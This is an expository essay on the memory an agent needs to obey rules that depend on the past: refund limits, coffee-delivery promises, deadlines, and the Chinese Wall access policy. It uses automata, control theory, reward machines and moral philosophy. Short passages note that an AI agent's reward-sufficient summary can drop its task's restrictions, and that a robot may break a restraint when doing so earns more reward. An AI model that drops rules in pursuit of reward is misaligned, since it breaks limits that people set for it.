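# What memory an agent needs to keep promises, quotas and other rules that depend on the past

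## How a rule can depend on the past, and how to measure the memory it needs

Some rules concern a single action, such as a speed limit or a ban on selling alcohol to children. Other rules also depend on what happened before the action. A promise binds someone from the moment they make it until they keep it. A fishing quota allows the last tonne within the limit and forbids the next one, although the two catches look alike. An agent that follows such a rule, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, has to remember something about its past. Automata theory, control theory and game theory have each developed ways to work out how much it has to remember, and what goes wrong when it remembers less.

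### The refund clerk

A clerk at a shop's returns desk must follow one rule: each customer may have at most one refund. Customers come up one at a time. The clerk sees who is there and what they want, then pays or refuses. The *history* is the full sequence of these requests and decisions so far. The *memory state* is what the clerk remembers from one customer to the next. A *policy* is how the clerk chooses the next action, given the memory state and what the clerk now sees.

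Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, reduces an agent to two functions. One picks an action from the current memory state. The other computes the new memory state from the old one, the action and the new observation: m′ = U(m, a, o). The whole history is itself a possible memory state, and with it the clerk can follow any rule at all. But it grows with every customer, which is why Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, study agents that keep a compressed state instead. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.)

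A rule is *Markovian* if the present situation alone determines what it permits. The refund rule is *non-Markovian* because Ana can come to the desk with the same coat and the same request on two different days, and the clerk is allowed to pay on the first day but not on the second.

Sinha and Mahajan use a fixed window of recent observations as their example of a memory that can be insufficient. Under the refund rule, a clerk who remembers only the last fifty transactions will pay Ana twice if her first refund was fifty-one transactions ago, and a longer window only delays the mistake. But the clerk needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact about Ana, whether she has already had her refund, so how far back a rule reaches doesn't determine how much memory it needs.

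### Equivalent histories

Two histories are *equivalent* for a rule if the rule permits the same continuations after both. If Ana is the only customer, the histories without a breach fall into two classes, those in which she has had no refund and those in which she has had one. The date of the refund, the item and the number of times she asked unsuccessfully make no difference. Distinguishing two classes takes one bit of memory, and n bits can distinguish 2 to the power n classes. With ten customers, there is one class for each possible set of customers who have had their refund, which makes 1,024 classes and requires ten bits.

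In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that this count exactly measures the memory a rule needs. Their theorem is about automata, which are machines with a list of states and a table that gives the next state after each event. A finite automaton can separate the permitted sequences of events from the forbidden ones if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

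A memory needs at least one state per class. If it had fewer, two histories from different classes would leave it in the same state. Some continuation is allowed after one of these histories and forbidden after the other, but the memory would end in the same state in both cases, so any verdict based on it would be wrong in one of them. One state per class is enough, because two equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same event follows both, so the current class and the next event always determine the next class.

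The count can also be infinite. If the rule were that no customer may have more refunds than purchases, the clerk would have to track the difference between the two. That difference has no upper limit, so no finite automaton could track it.

An agent can sometimes manage with less memory, because it acts on what it sees as well as on what it remembers. Its memory only has to distinguish classes that can produce the same observation. If the shop stamps the receipt whenever it pays a refund, and customers must show the receipt, the clerk needs no memory. The two classes still exist, but the clerk can tell them apart by the stamp, which is an *external record*.

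Zhang and Shell (2022), in *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently*, apply the general form of this idea to small programs that turn a robot's observations into outputs. They call two states compatible if their outputs agree on every sequence of observations that could follow both. Compatible states are candidates for merging, but unlike equivalence, compatibility does not sort states into separate groups. State A may be compatible with B, and B with C, because no observation can follow both members of either pair, while some observation can follow both A and C and require a different output from each. B could then merge with either A or C. Merging two states can also force later states to merge, because the merged state needs a single successor for each observation. Finding the smallest memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every case,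 and Zhang and Shell show that the choice of groups and the forced mergers are each enough to make it so.

For agents that act partly at random, the same test applies to probabilities. Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, describe the smallest classical memory for a given behaviour, in which two histories share a memory state exactly when they lead to the same probabilities of action for every possible sequence of future inputs. They measure the size of this memory by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to store it, which can be far below the worst case. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and each has had a refund with probability 1%, independently. One tick-box per customer takes 10,000 bits, while a well-compressed list of the refunds takes about 808 bits on average. The clerk still needs space for a longer list in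 case more customers than expected have had refunds.

Elliott and colleagues also show that quantum memory can be smaller than the classical minimum, in some cases by an unlimited factor. It does not help with a strict rule, because they prove that two quantum memory states can overlap only as much as the behaviours that follow from them. A state after which the agent certainly pays therefore cannot overlap with one after which it certainly refuses.

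An outsider can use an agent's behaviour alone to estimate a lower bound on the memory it needs. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, define the memory capacity of a policy as the smallest number of memory states that can reproduce it. They prove that the logarithm of this number is at least the information that the past gives about the agent's current action to an observer who already knows its current observation. They tried the method on programs trained to play 49 Atari games, recording 10,000 plays of each. Every program received the last four frames of the screen, but how much it used the older frames varied sharply from game to game.

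The method gives the right answer for a clerk with one customer. If half of Ana's requests come after a refund, her past carries one bit of information about the clerk's decision, and the clerk needs one bit of memory. With ten customers, the bound is loose. The clerk needs ten bits of memory, but each choice between paying and refusing can reveal at most one of them.

### When the memory fails

Suppose the clerk's memory is the same whether or not Ana has had her refund, and nothing the clerk can see shows which is true. The clerk must then pay with the same probability q in both cases. If Ana has already had a refund, the clerk pays wrongly with probability q. If she has not, the clerk refuses wrongly with probability 1 − q. The two error rates always sum to 1, so changing q lowers one only by raising the other. Always refusing gives 0 and 1, and tossing a coin gives one half and one half.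 But if a limit only has to hold on average, a well-chosen q can replace counting.

Most real memories are somewhere between perfect and useless. Let P(m) be the probability that the clerk's memory is in state m when Ana has had no refund, and Q(m) the probability when she has had one. Let r(m) be the probability that the clerk pays in state m. Then:

wrongful refunds + wrongful refusals = Σ Q(m) r(m) + Σ P(m) (1 − r(m)) = 1 − Σ (P(m) − Q(m)) r(m)

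The last sum is largest when the clerk pays in exactly those states where P(m) is greater than Q(m). Its largest value is the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the biggest gap between the probabilities of any one set of memory states under P and under Q. This distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no state in common. So the two error rates always sum to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, and paying in those states achieves that minimum. This result is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents as a limit on any test between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are the two histories, and the memory is the only data.

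Two faulty ledgers can have the same distance but allow different errors. The first lacks an entry for 10% of refunds but never has a false entry. The second has an entry for every refund, but also has a false entry for 10% of the customers who never had a refund. The distance is 0.9 for both, so the two error rates sum to at least 10% with either ledger. With the second ledger, a clerk who refuses whenever there is an entry makes no wrongful refunds and wrongly refuses 10% of honest customers. With the first, the clerk can rule out wrongful refunds only by refusing even when there is no entry, which means refusing every honest customer. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) identifies this weakness in arguments from total variation, which constrain only the sum of the two error rates. It replaces the single condition with two, one for each kind of error, using the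 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that depends on which distribution comes first. The distinction matters for rules because people rarely regard a breach and a needless refusal as equally bad.

### Information states

A clerk with an unreliable ledger cannot be sure whether Ana has had a refund, so it is natural to carry forward a probability. Suppose one in five of the people who ask have already had their refund, and the clerk uses the first ledger, with its missing entries. If Ana's page is blank, the probability that she has had a refund drops from 20% to about 2.4%. Control theorists call such a probability, worked out from everything the agent has seen and done, a *belief state*. Work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965 showed that an agent can plan just as well from its belief state as from its full history. However, Sinha and Mahajan point out that updating the belief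 state can take a lot of computation, and that the agent must know in advance how its surroundings behave, including how often the ledger is wrong.

The belief state is one kind of *information state*, a summary of the history that is as good as the whole history for some stated purpose. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) give two conditions for such a summary. For each action the agent might take, it must give the same expected reward as the full history would, and the same prediction of the summary's own next value. They prove that an agent can plan as well with a summary that meets both conditions as with the full history. Such summaries can be very small. For a machine that wears out unseen between inspections, the agent needs to know only the machine's condition after the last inspection and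 the time since then.

Subramanian and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1958 paper by the same Nerode. He required a state to be sufficient to work out a system's outputs from its inputs, whereas they require it to be sufficient to evaluate performance, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward. In one of their examples, a system has two parts, the reward depends only on the first, and the first evolves independently of the second. The first part alone is then an information state.

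This is harmless if the reward covers everything that matters, but a summary that is sufficient for the reward can omit what a rule outside the reward needs. Suppose the shop rates its clerk only on how fast the queue moves, and paying a refund takes as long as refusing one. The length of the queue could then be a perfect information state. A clerk who remembered nothing else would get the best possible rating but would have no way to keep the refund rule. The same problem arises when an AI agent's summary of its work keeps the task but drops the restrictions on it. If the rating included a penalty for second refunds, the same two conditions would require the summary to include the refund record.

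In practice agents have to learn their summaries, which are inexact. Subramanian and colleagues define an *approximate information state*, which may be off by up to ε in expected reward and up to δ in predicting its own next value. They prove that the resulting loss is at most twice the sum of the reward errors over all remaining steps and the weighted prediction errors, where the weights reflect how much a prediction error can change later rewards. The guarantee weakens as the task gets longer because the errors add up.

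For rules, it matters that the definition requires the error limits to hold after every history, including rare ones. Suppose the shop values a rightful refund at +1 and a wrongful one at −9. A summary that merges the two histories has to predict a single number for both, so ε is at least 5. Twice that is 10, the entire difference between the two outcomes, so the guarantee is worthless. It should be, because a clerk using this summary cannot tell the cases apart. A summary learned from data may not meet this standard. Training reduces errors on the histories in the data, so if hardly anyone in the data asks for a second refund, a summary that forgets refunds will appear accurate.

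### Full and cautious compliance

The forgetful clerk can still avoid ever breaking the refund rule by refusing everybody. This is *cautious compliance*, in which the agent never breaks the rule but gives up some actions that the rule permits. *Full compliance* means never breaking the rule while remaining free to do everything it permits. The two can need very different amounts of memory.

The condition for full compliance comes from supervisory control theory, which engineers use to design controllers for systems such as production lines and traffic lights. The controller observes some of the events in a sequence and blocks certain events from happening next. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) restates a requirement called observability, which Feng Lin and W. Murray Wonham introduced. It requires that if two histories look the same to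 the controller, and an event is permitted after the first and possible after the second, the event is also permitted after the second. Provided the controller can block whatever needs blocking, it can allow exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if this requirement holds. The forgetful clerk fails the requirement because two histories look the same to the clerk, but a refund is permitted after one and possible but forbidden after the other.

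*Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) gives the exact amount of memory needed for cautious compliance. It treats the problem as a game in which an agent tries never to complete a forbidden sequence, whatever its surroundings do. One memory state per class of equivalent histories is always enough, but the agent can often use fewer. One class is stricter than another if everything permitted after the first is also permitted after the second. An agent that acts as if it were in the stricter class stays safe in both, so it need not tell them apart. It cannot merge two classes in this way if each permits something that the other forbids. In the worst case, the number of memory states the agent needs is the size of the largest set of classes in which no class is stricter than another. That number is enough in any surroundings where the rule can be kept at all (with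 a technical condition on infinite cases), and some surroundings require it.

With Ana as the only customer, "one refund" is stricter than "no refund", so the two classes form a ladder and the clerk needs no memory. With a second customer, Ben, the classes no longer form a ladder. After a refund to either customer, the clerk may still pay the other, so neither of these two classes is stricter. The clerk still needs no memory while free to refuse both customers. But if the manager orders the clerk to refund one of them today and lets the clerk choose which, the clerk can obey without breaking the rule only by remembering who has had a refund, which takes two memory states.

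For ten customers, the largest set of classes of this kind has 252 members, one for each way to pick five people out of ten. Telling them apart takes just under eight bits, compared with ten for full compliance. Caution therefore saves very little memory in surroundings that force the clerk to act, and saves a lot only where the clerk always has the option of doing nothing.

A duty to act takes that option away. Suppose each customer is also entitled to the first refund they ask for. Refusing everybody now breaks a rule too, so both kinds of error are breaches, and a clerk whose memory is the same in both cases cannot bring the sum of the two error rates below 1. An agent could easily meet a duty alone without memory, by paying everyone who asks, but most duties have a limit, such as one refund, one vote or one repayment of a loan. The limit forbids going further, so an agent bound by both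 the duty and the limit needs to know whether it has reached the limit.

Tong and Cai study controllers that can act only by forcing events. If a controller forces an event after one history, it must also force that event after every history that looks the same to it, wherever the event is possible. Forcing an event prevents any other event from happening at that point. They find the exact condition under which a controller can still produce precisely the permitted behaviour. They also prove that two sets of behaviour can each meet this condition while their combination does not, so there is generally no single most permissive controller.

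The clerk can be in a similar position. Suppose the shop opens only on Monday and Tuesday, Ana can ask once a day, and the clerk has no memory but can see a calendar. Paying only on Monday is safe, and so is paying only on Tuesday. Each policy allows a payment the other forbids, but a clerk who allowed both could pay Ana twice. The clerk therefore has to pick one day, and a customer who comes only on the other day doesn't get the refund they are due.

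## The coffee robot: keeping a promise until it is fulfilled

The clerk's record of Ana changes once, when she gets her refund, and never changes back. An office robot's record of its promises may have to change many times, because the robot can agree to fetch a coffee, deliver it, and agree to fetch another an hour later. To keep its promises, it has to know whether one is open now, not just that someone once asked for coffee.

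Planning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the reward at each step depends only on the current state and the last action. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) points out that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, which such a reward cannot capture. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) illustrates the problem with a robot that should bring coffee only after a request.

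### Paying for coffee only on request

Suppose the state records where the robot is, whether it is holding a cup, and whether anyone is asking for coffee right now. At ten o'clock the robot puts a cup on Priya's desk. The delivery should earn a reward of 1 if she asked for it ten minutes ago and 0 if nobody asked. But the state at ten o'clock is the same in both cases, so a reward based on that state can't differ between them. A reward high enough to make the trip worthwhile also rewards unwanted coffee, and with a lower one the robot won't bring the coffee Priya asked for. A lamp on her desk that turned on when she asked and stayed lit until the coffee came would solve the problem, as the stamped receipt did for the clerk.

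Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove instead described such rewards in a temporal logic of the past. This logic adds several operators to "and", "or" and "not", and the coffee rule needs two of them. "Previously A" is true if A was true one step ago. "A since B" is true if B was true at some step and A has been true at every step after that one, up to now.

One obvious formula is "coffee now, and a request at some time in the past". But Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, explain that a formula of this form rewards every delivery after the first request, so one request in January would justify coffee all year. They also give a formula from the 1996 paper that rewards only the first delivery after a request:

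coffee and previously (no coffee since request)

The robot can check this without searching its whole history. "A since B" is true now exactly when B is true now, or when A is true now and "A since B" was true one step ago. Writing "pending" for "no coffee since request" gives:

pending(t) = request(t) or [pending(t − 1) and not coffee(t)]

reward(t) = 1 if coffee(t) and pending(t − 1), otherwise 0

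The past now matters only through pending(t − 1), a single yes-or-no flag. Adding the flag to the state makes the reward Markovian.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, turned this step into a general method. It adds yes-or-no variables to track the parts of a formula that refer to the past, and never needs more variables than the formula has temporal operators. The coffee formula has two operators and needs one variable. Thiébaux and colleagues explain that the problem enlarged with these variables can replace the original because each action has the same effects with the same probabilities, and each history earns the same reward. The best policy for the enlarged problem is therefore also the best for the original.

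### Reward machines

A *reward machine* expresses the same idea as an automaton. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a longer account. At each step the machine reads which relevant events have just happened, moves to its next state and pays a reward. The coffee robot's machine has two states:

| State before | Events in this step | State after | Reward |
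|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | none, or coffee only | Idle | 0 |
| Idle | request, with or without coffee | Pending | 0 |
| Pending | none, or another request | Pending | 0 |
| Pending | coffee | Idle | 1 |
| Pending | coffee and a new request | Pending | 1 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes the machine's role as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. The table also speeds up learning. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each state. A version for reward machines uses every experience to update the estimates for all the machine's states at once. If the robot carries a cup to Priya's desk with no request pending, it earns nothing, but the table shows that the same trip would have earned 1 with a request pending. The robot can therefore learn the value of a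 requested delivery from an unrequested one.

A rule can need very little memory and still be impossible to write in the past-tense logic. Suppose every second request comes with a biscuit. The robot needs only one bit to track whether the number of requests so far is odd or even. Thiébaux and colleagues note that the logic cannot express odd and even counts, although a reward machine can do so with two states. Brafman and colleagues use a richer logic that covers every rule a finite automaton can track, and they build the smallest enlarged MDP for each. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though they report that it is usually manageable.

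Someone other than the robot's designer can also impose the rule. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the *restraining bolt*, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and temporal formulas, and it gives the robot extra rewards for satisfying the formulas. They proved that the robot can learn to take account of both its own rewards and the bolt's if it sees the current state of the bolt's automata, even if it cannot see what the bolt's sensors detect. The bolt therefore works as an external record as well as an incentive. But the robot can still break the rule when doing so earns more reward overall. If a late coffee loses it 1 point and an errand that delays the coffee earns it 2, the robot does best by running the errand.

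### How many states a promise needs

Now suppose the robot promises to deliver within five steps of a request, and further requests before delivery change nothing. The machine needs an idle state and one state for each number of steps left, from five down to one. It can't merge any two of these five states, because if the robot keeps waiting, the deadline passes sooner in one than in the other. The machine also needs a seventh state for a broken promise, which it enters if the last step passes without a delivery.

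To keep track of independent promises of this kind to ten colleagues, the robot needs 7 to the power 10 states, or 282,475,249, which take 29 bits to store. Most of that memory is needed because all ten promises can be open at once. If the robot turns down new requests until it has settled the current one, it needs only the idle state and six further states for each colleague. That makes 61 states, which fit in six bits, a saving of over 20 bits.

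A small change in the wording of a deadline can also greatly change how much memory the robot needs. Suppose the reward is for coffee *exactly* five steps after a request, and requests can come at any step. The robot then has to remember whether there was a request at each of the last five steps, which takes five bits, or 32 states. If the reward is for coffee *within* five steps of a request, the robot only has to remember how long ago the latest request was, which takes six states. The 1997 method uses five variables for each rule, and the paper acknowledges that the method does not always find the smallest memory.

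They argue that a planner can make up for this by ignoring variables that do not affect the best policy. In their example, an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes every delivery too risky, the best policy is to stay put, so the time of the order no longer matters. But the agent may still owe the customer an explanation or amends, which it cannot give if it has forgotten the order.

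### Why a broken promise needs its own state

Under a plain prohibition, an agent that always complies never has to store the fact of a breach. But the coffee robot can break its promise through no fault of its own, for instance if the coffee machine fails. Its next action should then depend on the breach. Suppose it must apologise after missing a deadline. If it merged "broken" with "idle", it would never apologise, and it could escape any promise by letting the deadline pass. Merging "broken" with "one step left" would make it act as if it could still be on time.

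Philosophers call a duty that arises from a breach a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. Roderick Chisholm gave the standard example in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. In fact he does not go. These four statements are consistent and none follows from the others, but the deontic logic of the time (the logic of obligation and permission) could not represent them without making them inconsistent or making one follow from the others. An automaton can represent the case easily, because staying at home is an event that leads to a different state with its own duties.

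Some legal logicians object that temporal logic is the wrong language for obligations. Guido Governatori argued this in a 2015 paper, *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will*. The formula "coffee always follows a request within five steps" describes what happens. If the coffee does not come, the formula is false, but the robot still had the obligation. If a colleague brings Priya a coffee, the formula may be true even though the robot did nothing. Governatori also constructed a paradox, modelled on real legislation, in which obligations, permissions and the duties triggered by a breach interact.

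This is a serious objection to judging whether someone has met their obligations by the truth of one formula, but it matters less for the count of memory states. Whatever logic determines which duties are in force, they depend on what has happened, so an automaton can track them as long as there are finitely many combinations. But the test for merging two histories has to be stricter, requiring that they leave the same duties in force as well as permit the same actions.

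### Promises that may fail

The robot cannot guarantee coffee if the machine may break down. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) proposes that an agent should promise a probability instead, such as a 95% chance of delivery on time. The agent keeps the promise if it follows a policy that gives at least that chance, even if the coffee does not arrive on time.

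In one example, a robot can open a gate for a person by pressing a switch that works 70% of the time. The chance of success is 91% with two tries and 97.3% with three, so a robot that promises a 95% chance must be ready to try three times. The result alone does not show whether the robot kept its promise. A robot that tries and fails all three times has kept it, while one that planned to leave after one try has broken it even if that try happens to work.

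The robot has a reason to leave early because a crowd may gather around the switch, which lowers its reward for staying. If it can see whether the gate is open, it could press the switch until the gate opens. This needs no memory of earlier tries, but it may keep the robot in the crowd for a long time. To leave as soon as the promise allows, the robot has to count its tries. After two failures, the next try still has only a 70% chance of working, so the robot can't tell from its current prospects whether it is on course to keep the promise. It needs a record of what it has already done or of what its original plan still requires. Economists working on long-term contracts carry that remaining requirement forward as a single number.

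Under older accounts, an agent could drop a commitment once it believed the goal was impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Durfee and Singh object that this makes promises too weak to rely on, since a slightly better opportunity would release the agent. Their preferred algorithm accounts for possible changes in circumstances before the agent promises anything. The robot may then promise less at the start, but it never gains by abandoning its plan.

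### Learned machines and learned memories

In the examples so far, a person writes the reward machine, but language models can now do much of this work. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a language model to turn plain-English tasks, such as picking up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one, into reward machines. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine behaved exactly like one written by an expert. When the model also received the expert's list of relevant events, the machine did so in all 120.

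Detecting the events was harder. A second model inferred from images which events had occurred, and each mistake could put the machine in the wrong state. In a task where a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, a robot that treated every judgement as correct succeeded 16% of the time. One that kept a probability for each machine state succeeded 53% of the time, and one with perfect information about events succeeded 97% of the time. A coffee robot that mishears a request has a similar problem, because its flag stays wrong until a later event corrects it.

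A robot may also have to infer the machine from experience. Corazza and colleagues show that random variation in the rewards can make standard methods add more and more states to account for the noise. Their method lets each transition give a random reward, so it can find a small machine with the correct average rewards.

The smallest machine that predicts every reward correctly can lack memory that the agent needs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that must find a key, enter a locked room, visit the toilet there, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The reward for sitting depends only on whether the agent has visited the toilet, so two states are enough to predict it. But in the corridor the agent also needs to know whether it has the key. Wu and colleagues add a second automaton,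 a *transition machine*, to record the past events that affect what the agent will observe next. The coffee robot would need one if it had to collect a badge before it could enter the kitchen.

Many agents have no explicit automaton and rely on a neural network to learn what to remember. A fixed window of recent observations can fail them, as it failed the clerk. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) studies a maze in which a colour at the entrance shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The paper's agent learns which observation to discard whenever a new one arrives. It needs room for only two observations, the colour and the current one, however long the corridor is.

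Whether a network learns to keep the right information depends on how it is rewarded. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested five kinds of learned memory on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it must find the path by trial and remember it. When the only reward was for finishing, agents with memory succeeded 14% to 20% of the time, compared with 6% for an agent without memory. Small extra rewards for progress along the path raised the two best to 67% and 75%. When similar rewards were given for re-entering squares the agent already knew, which was irrelevant to the task, none of the five succeeded more than 7% of the time.

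In another of their tasks, the agent had to look for an object near the start and use it later to choose a branch at a junction. Three of the five memories did no better than chance until the researchers added a bonus for exploring. With the bonus, every run with those three reached at least 68%. These networks could store the information, but without the bonus the agents had not learned to look for it.

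A temporal formula can also provide rewards for partial progress. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces yes-or-no verdicts with graded ones, so an agent gets feedback before it completes a long task. Agents learned better with graded verdicts than with yes-or-no ones when the grades carried useful information.

### A lower bound on the memory for a promise

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that any agent that performs well enough must have certain information in memory, however it learned. Their theorem concerns an agent that faces one of two hidden conditions, which have the same rewards but differ in how the world responds to the agent's actions. The theorem doesn't cover the original coffee problem, where the request changes the reward for a delivery, but it does cover a promise that changes how the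 other person reacts.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for getting coffee to someone who drinks it. Before its shift begins, its operator may have promised Priya a coffee, and the robot can find out from a screen at reception. Later it stands outside her closed door with a full cup. If she was promised a coffee, she will open the door when the robot knocks, but if it goes past, she will have it recalled and the coffee will be wasted. If she wasn't promised one, she will ignore the knock and the coffee will go cold, when someone in the canteen would have taken it. The scene at the door looks the same in both cases, but the robot should knock only if Priya was promised a coffee.

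Let ρ be the minimum probability that a near-optimal robot reaches the door, γᵗ the discount on rewards at that step, g the least that a wrong choice there costs, and ε the most reward the robot loses overall compared with the best policy. A wrong choice at the door reduces its total by at least ργᵗg times the probability of making it. That probability can therefore be at most

η = ε / (ργᵗg)

If ρ and γᵗ are both 0.9, g is 1 and ε is 0.1, then η is about 0.123. The robot must therefore knock at least 87.7% of the time with the promise and at most 12.3% of the time without it. Since it sees the same thing in both cases, the difference must come from its memory. The total variation distance between its memory distributions in the two cases must be at least 1 − 2η, or about 0.75. This step uses the earlier bound on the clerk's two error rates in reverse, inferring a difference in memory from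 good behaviour.

The theorem requires quite a lot:

- The hidden condition stays fixed throughout the episode, so a promise that the robot makes partway through is not covered.
- Every near-optimal policy has a good chance of reaching the same situation under both conditions.
- No action is right in both cases, and every wrong action costs at least g.
- One policy performs nearly optimally under both conditions.

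Discounting also weakens the result. If the robot values each step at 0.9 times the one before, and the other numbers stay the same, the bound falls to zero when the robot reaches the door at step 15 or later. An agent can then forget a promise that comes due late and still come close to the highest discounted reward, so a good score is weak evidence that it remembers distant promises.

Yamin and colleagues also tested agents in a small forked maze where a hidden setting could swap the "up" and "down" controls. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, compared with the 50% it would have achieved by always choosing the same direction. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first reached the fork, their memories held no information about the setting because nothing had revealed it yet. After they had tried one arm and come back, a simple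 classifier could identify the setting from their memories with at least 97% accuracy.

This illustrates the theorem but is not a strict test of it. An agent that takes the wrong arm can turn back and lose only a few hundredths of a point, so g is tiny and the theorem applies only to almost perfect agents. Agents that fail in 12% or more of their attempts are well outside that range.

### Does a forgotten promise still bind?

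The robot's flag records a promise, but the flag can be wrong while the promise is still in force. Moral philosophers have long asked whether a person's promise also remains binding after it is forgotten.

Friedrich Nietzsche began the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) with the problem of breeding an animal that can make promises. He saw forgetting as an active, healthy power that makes room for new experience. Promising needs an opposite power, which he called a "memory of the will". A person with this memory continues to will what they once willed, whatever happens in between. Nietzsche thought people had acquired it through pain and punishment. On this view, the robot needs a reward for delivering the coffee as well as the pending flag. With only the flag, it would remember Priya's request but not bring her the coffee.

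In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people have limited time to think, so they do better if they settle some matters in advance and don't reopen them without good reason. This explains what is wrong with abandoning a plan at every new temptation. It applies less well to forgetting, because someone who forgets a plan has not reconsidered it. It also doesn't explain what is special about promises. People may revise their own plans when they have good reason to, but normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.

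Suppose Tom promises to return Priya's book in June and then forgets. One could argue that the promise has lapsed, because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do and Tom cannot deliberately keep a promise he does not remember, but he could have written it down. Holly Smith's 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance* examines how far people are to blame in cases of this kind, where an earlier failure leaves them unaware of what they should do. Angela Smith argued in 2005 that people can be criticized for forgetting itself, because what they remember partly reflects what they care about. Her example was forgetting a close friend's birthday.

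If Tom did write it down and lost the diary in a fire, he is hardly to blame, but he still seems to owe Priya the book. When she reminds him in July, he has a reason to return it without making a new promise. If forgetting had ended the promise, she would only be telling him about something he used to owe. This suggests that forgetting can excuse a breach but does not cancel the promise.

The case is harder if Priya has forgotten too. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases the duty to keep a promise on the assurance the promise gives the other person. If Priya no longer expects anything, it is less clear whom Tom would be letting down. David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), holds that a promise gives the other person authority over what the promiser does. Priya has not used that authority to release Tom, so on this account he is still bound, even though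 neither of them knows it.

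## The Chinese Wall rule: access that depends on what was read before

The coffee robot can clear its flag once it has delivered the coffee. But a consultant who has read a client's confidential files still knows what they contain, so a rule about what the consultant may read next needs a lasting record. Financial firms face this problem when they advise competing companies. Their traditional answer is a "Chinese Wall", a barrier between one client's secrets and the people who advise its rivals.

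In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) turned this practice into a precise rule for computer systems. They sort files by company and put competing companies in the same group. A user may open a file if they have already read files from the same company or have read nothing from any company in its group. Maya, a new consultant, can open any file first. If she opens a file from Oil Company A, she may still read Bank A's files, but Oil Company B is permanently closed to her. If she had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A would be closed instead.

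The military security systems of the time, based on the Bell–LaPadula model, compared a fixed label on each file with a fixed clearance for each person. Brewer and Nash show that such a system could enforce the wall by assigning Maya one company from each group on her first day. Under this cautious compliance, Maya can never break the rule and nobody has to record what she reads, but she can't choose her clients freely. The method also fails when plans change. If a colleague falls ill and Maya has to take over a different oil company, her manager needs to know whether she has already opened the first one's files, and the labels don't show that.

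### A monitor that checks each step

A *monitor* decides whether to allow each action before it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such monitors as *security automata*. The monitor allows the next action if the automaton's table has an entry for it in the current state, and otherwise stops the program. Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no entry for sending.

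Ending Maya's whole session over one forbidden request would be harsh. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also skip a single action or insert extra ones. Skipping is enough for the Chinese Wall, as long as the monitor records only the reads it grants. If it also recorded refused requests, Maya could get Oil Company B's file by asking twice, because the second request would look like a return to a company she had already read.

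Cautious and full compliance closely match what Ligatti and colleagues call *conservative* and *precise* enforcement. Precise enforcement also requires the monitor to let every permitted action through without delay.

Schneider shows that monitors of this kind can enforce a rule only if every breach happens at a definite point. They cannot guarantee that a seller will deliver after being paid, because the seller can stop. They also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking information, because whether a file influenced a message depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only what happened. The Chinese Wall avoids this problem by blocking the second company's files, even for a consultant who would have kept the first company's secrets.

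The Chinese Wall rule supports Schneider's expectation that real security rules need only modest storage, even though a security automaton can have infinitely many states.

### Remembering a set

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it stores only the set of actions it has allowed so far, without their order or the number of times each happened. He called such a monitor a *shallow history automaton*. If its memory is the set H and it allows action a, its new memory is H with a added. The designer chooses only which actions to allow for each set.

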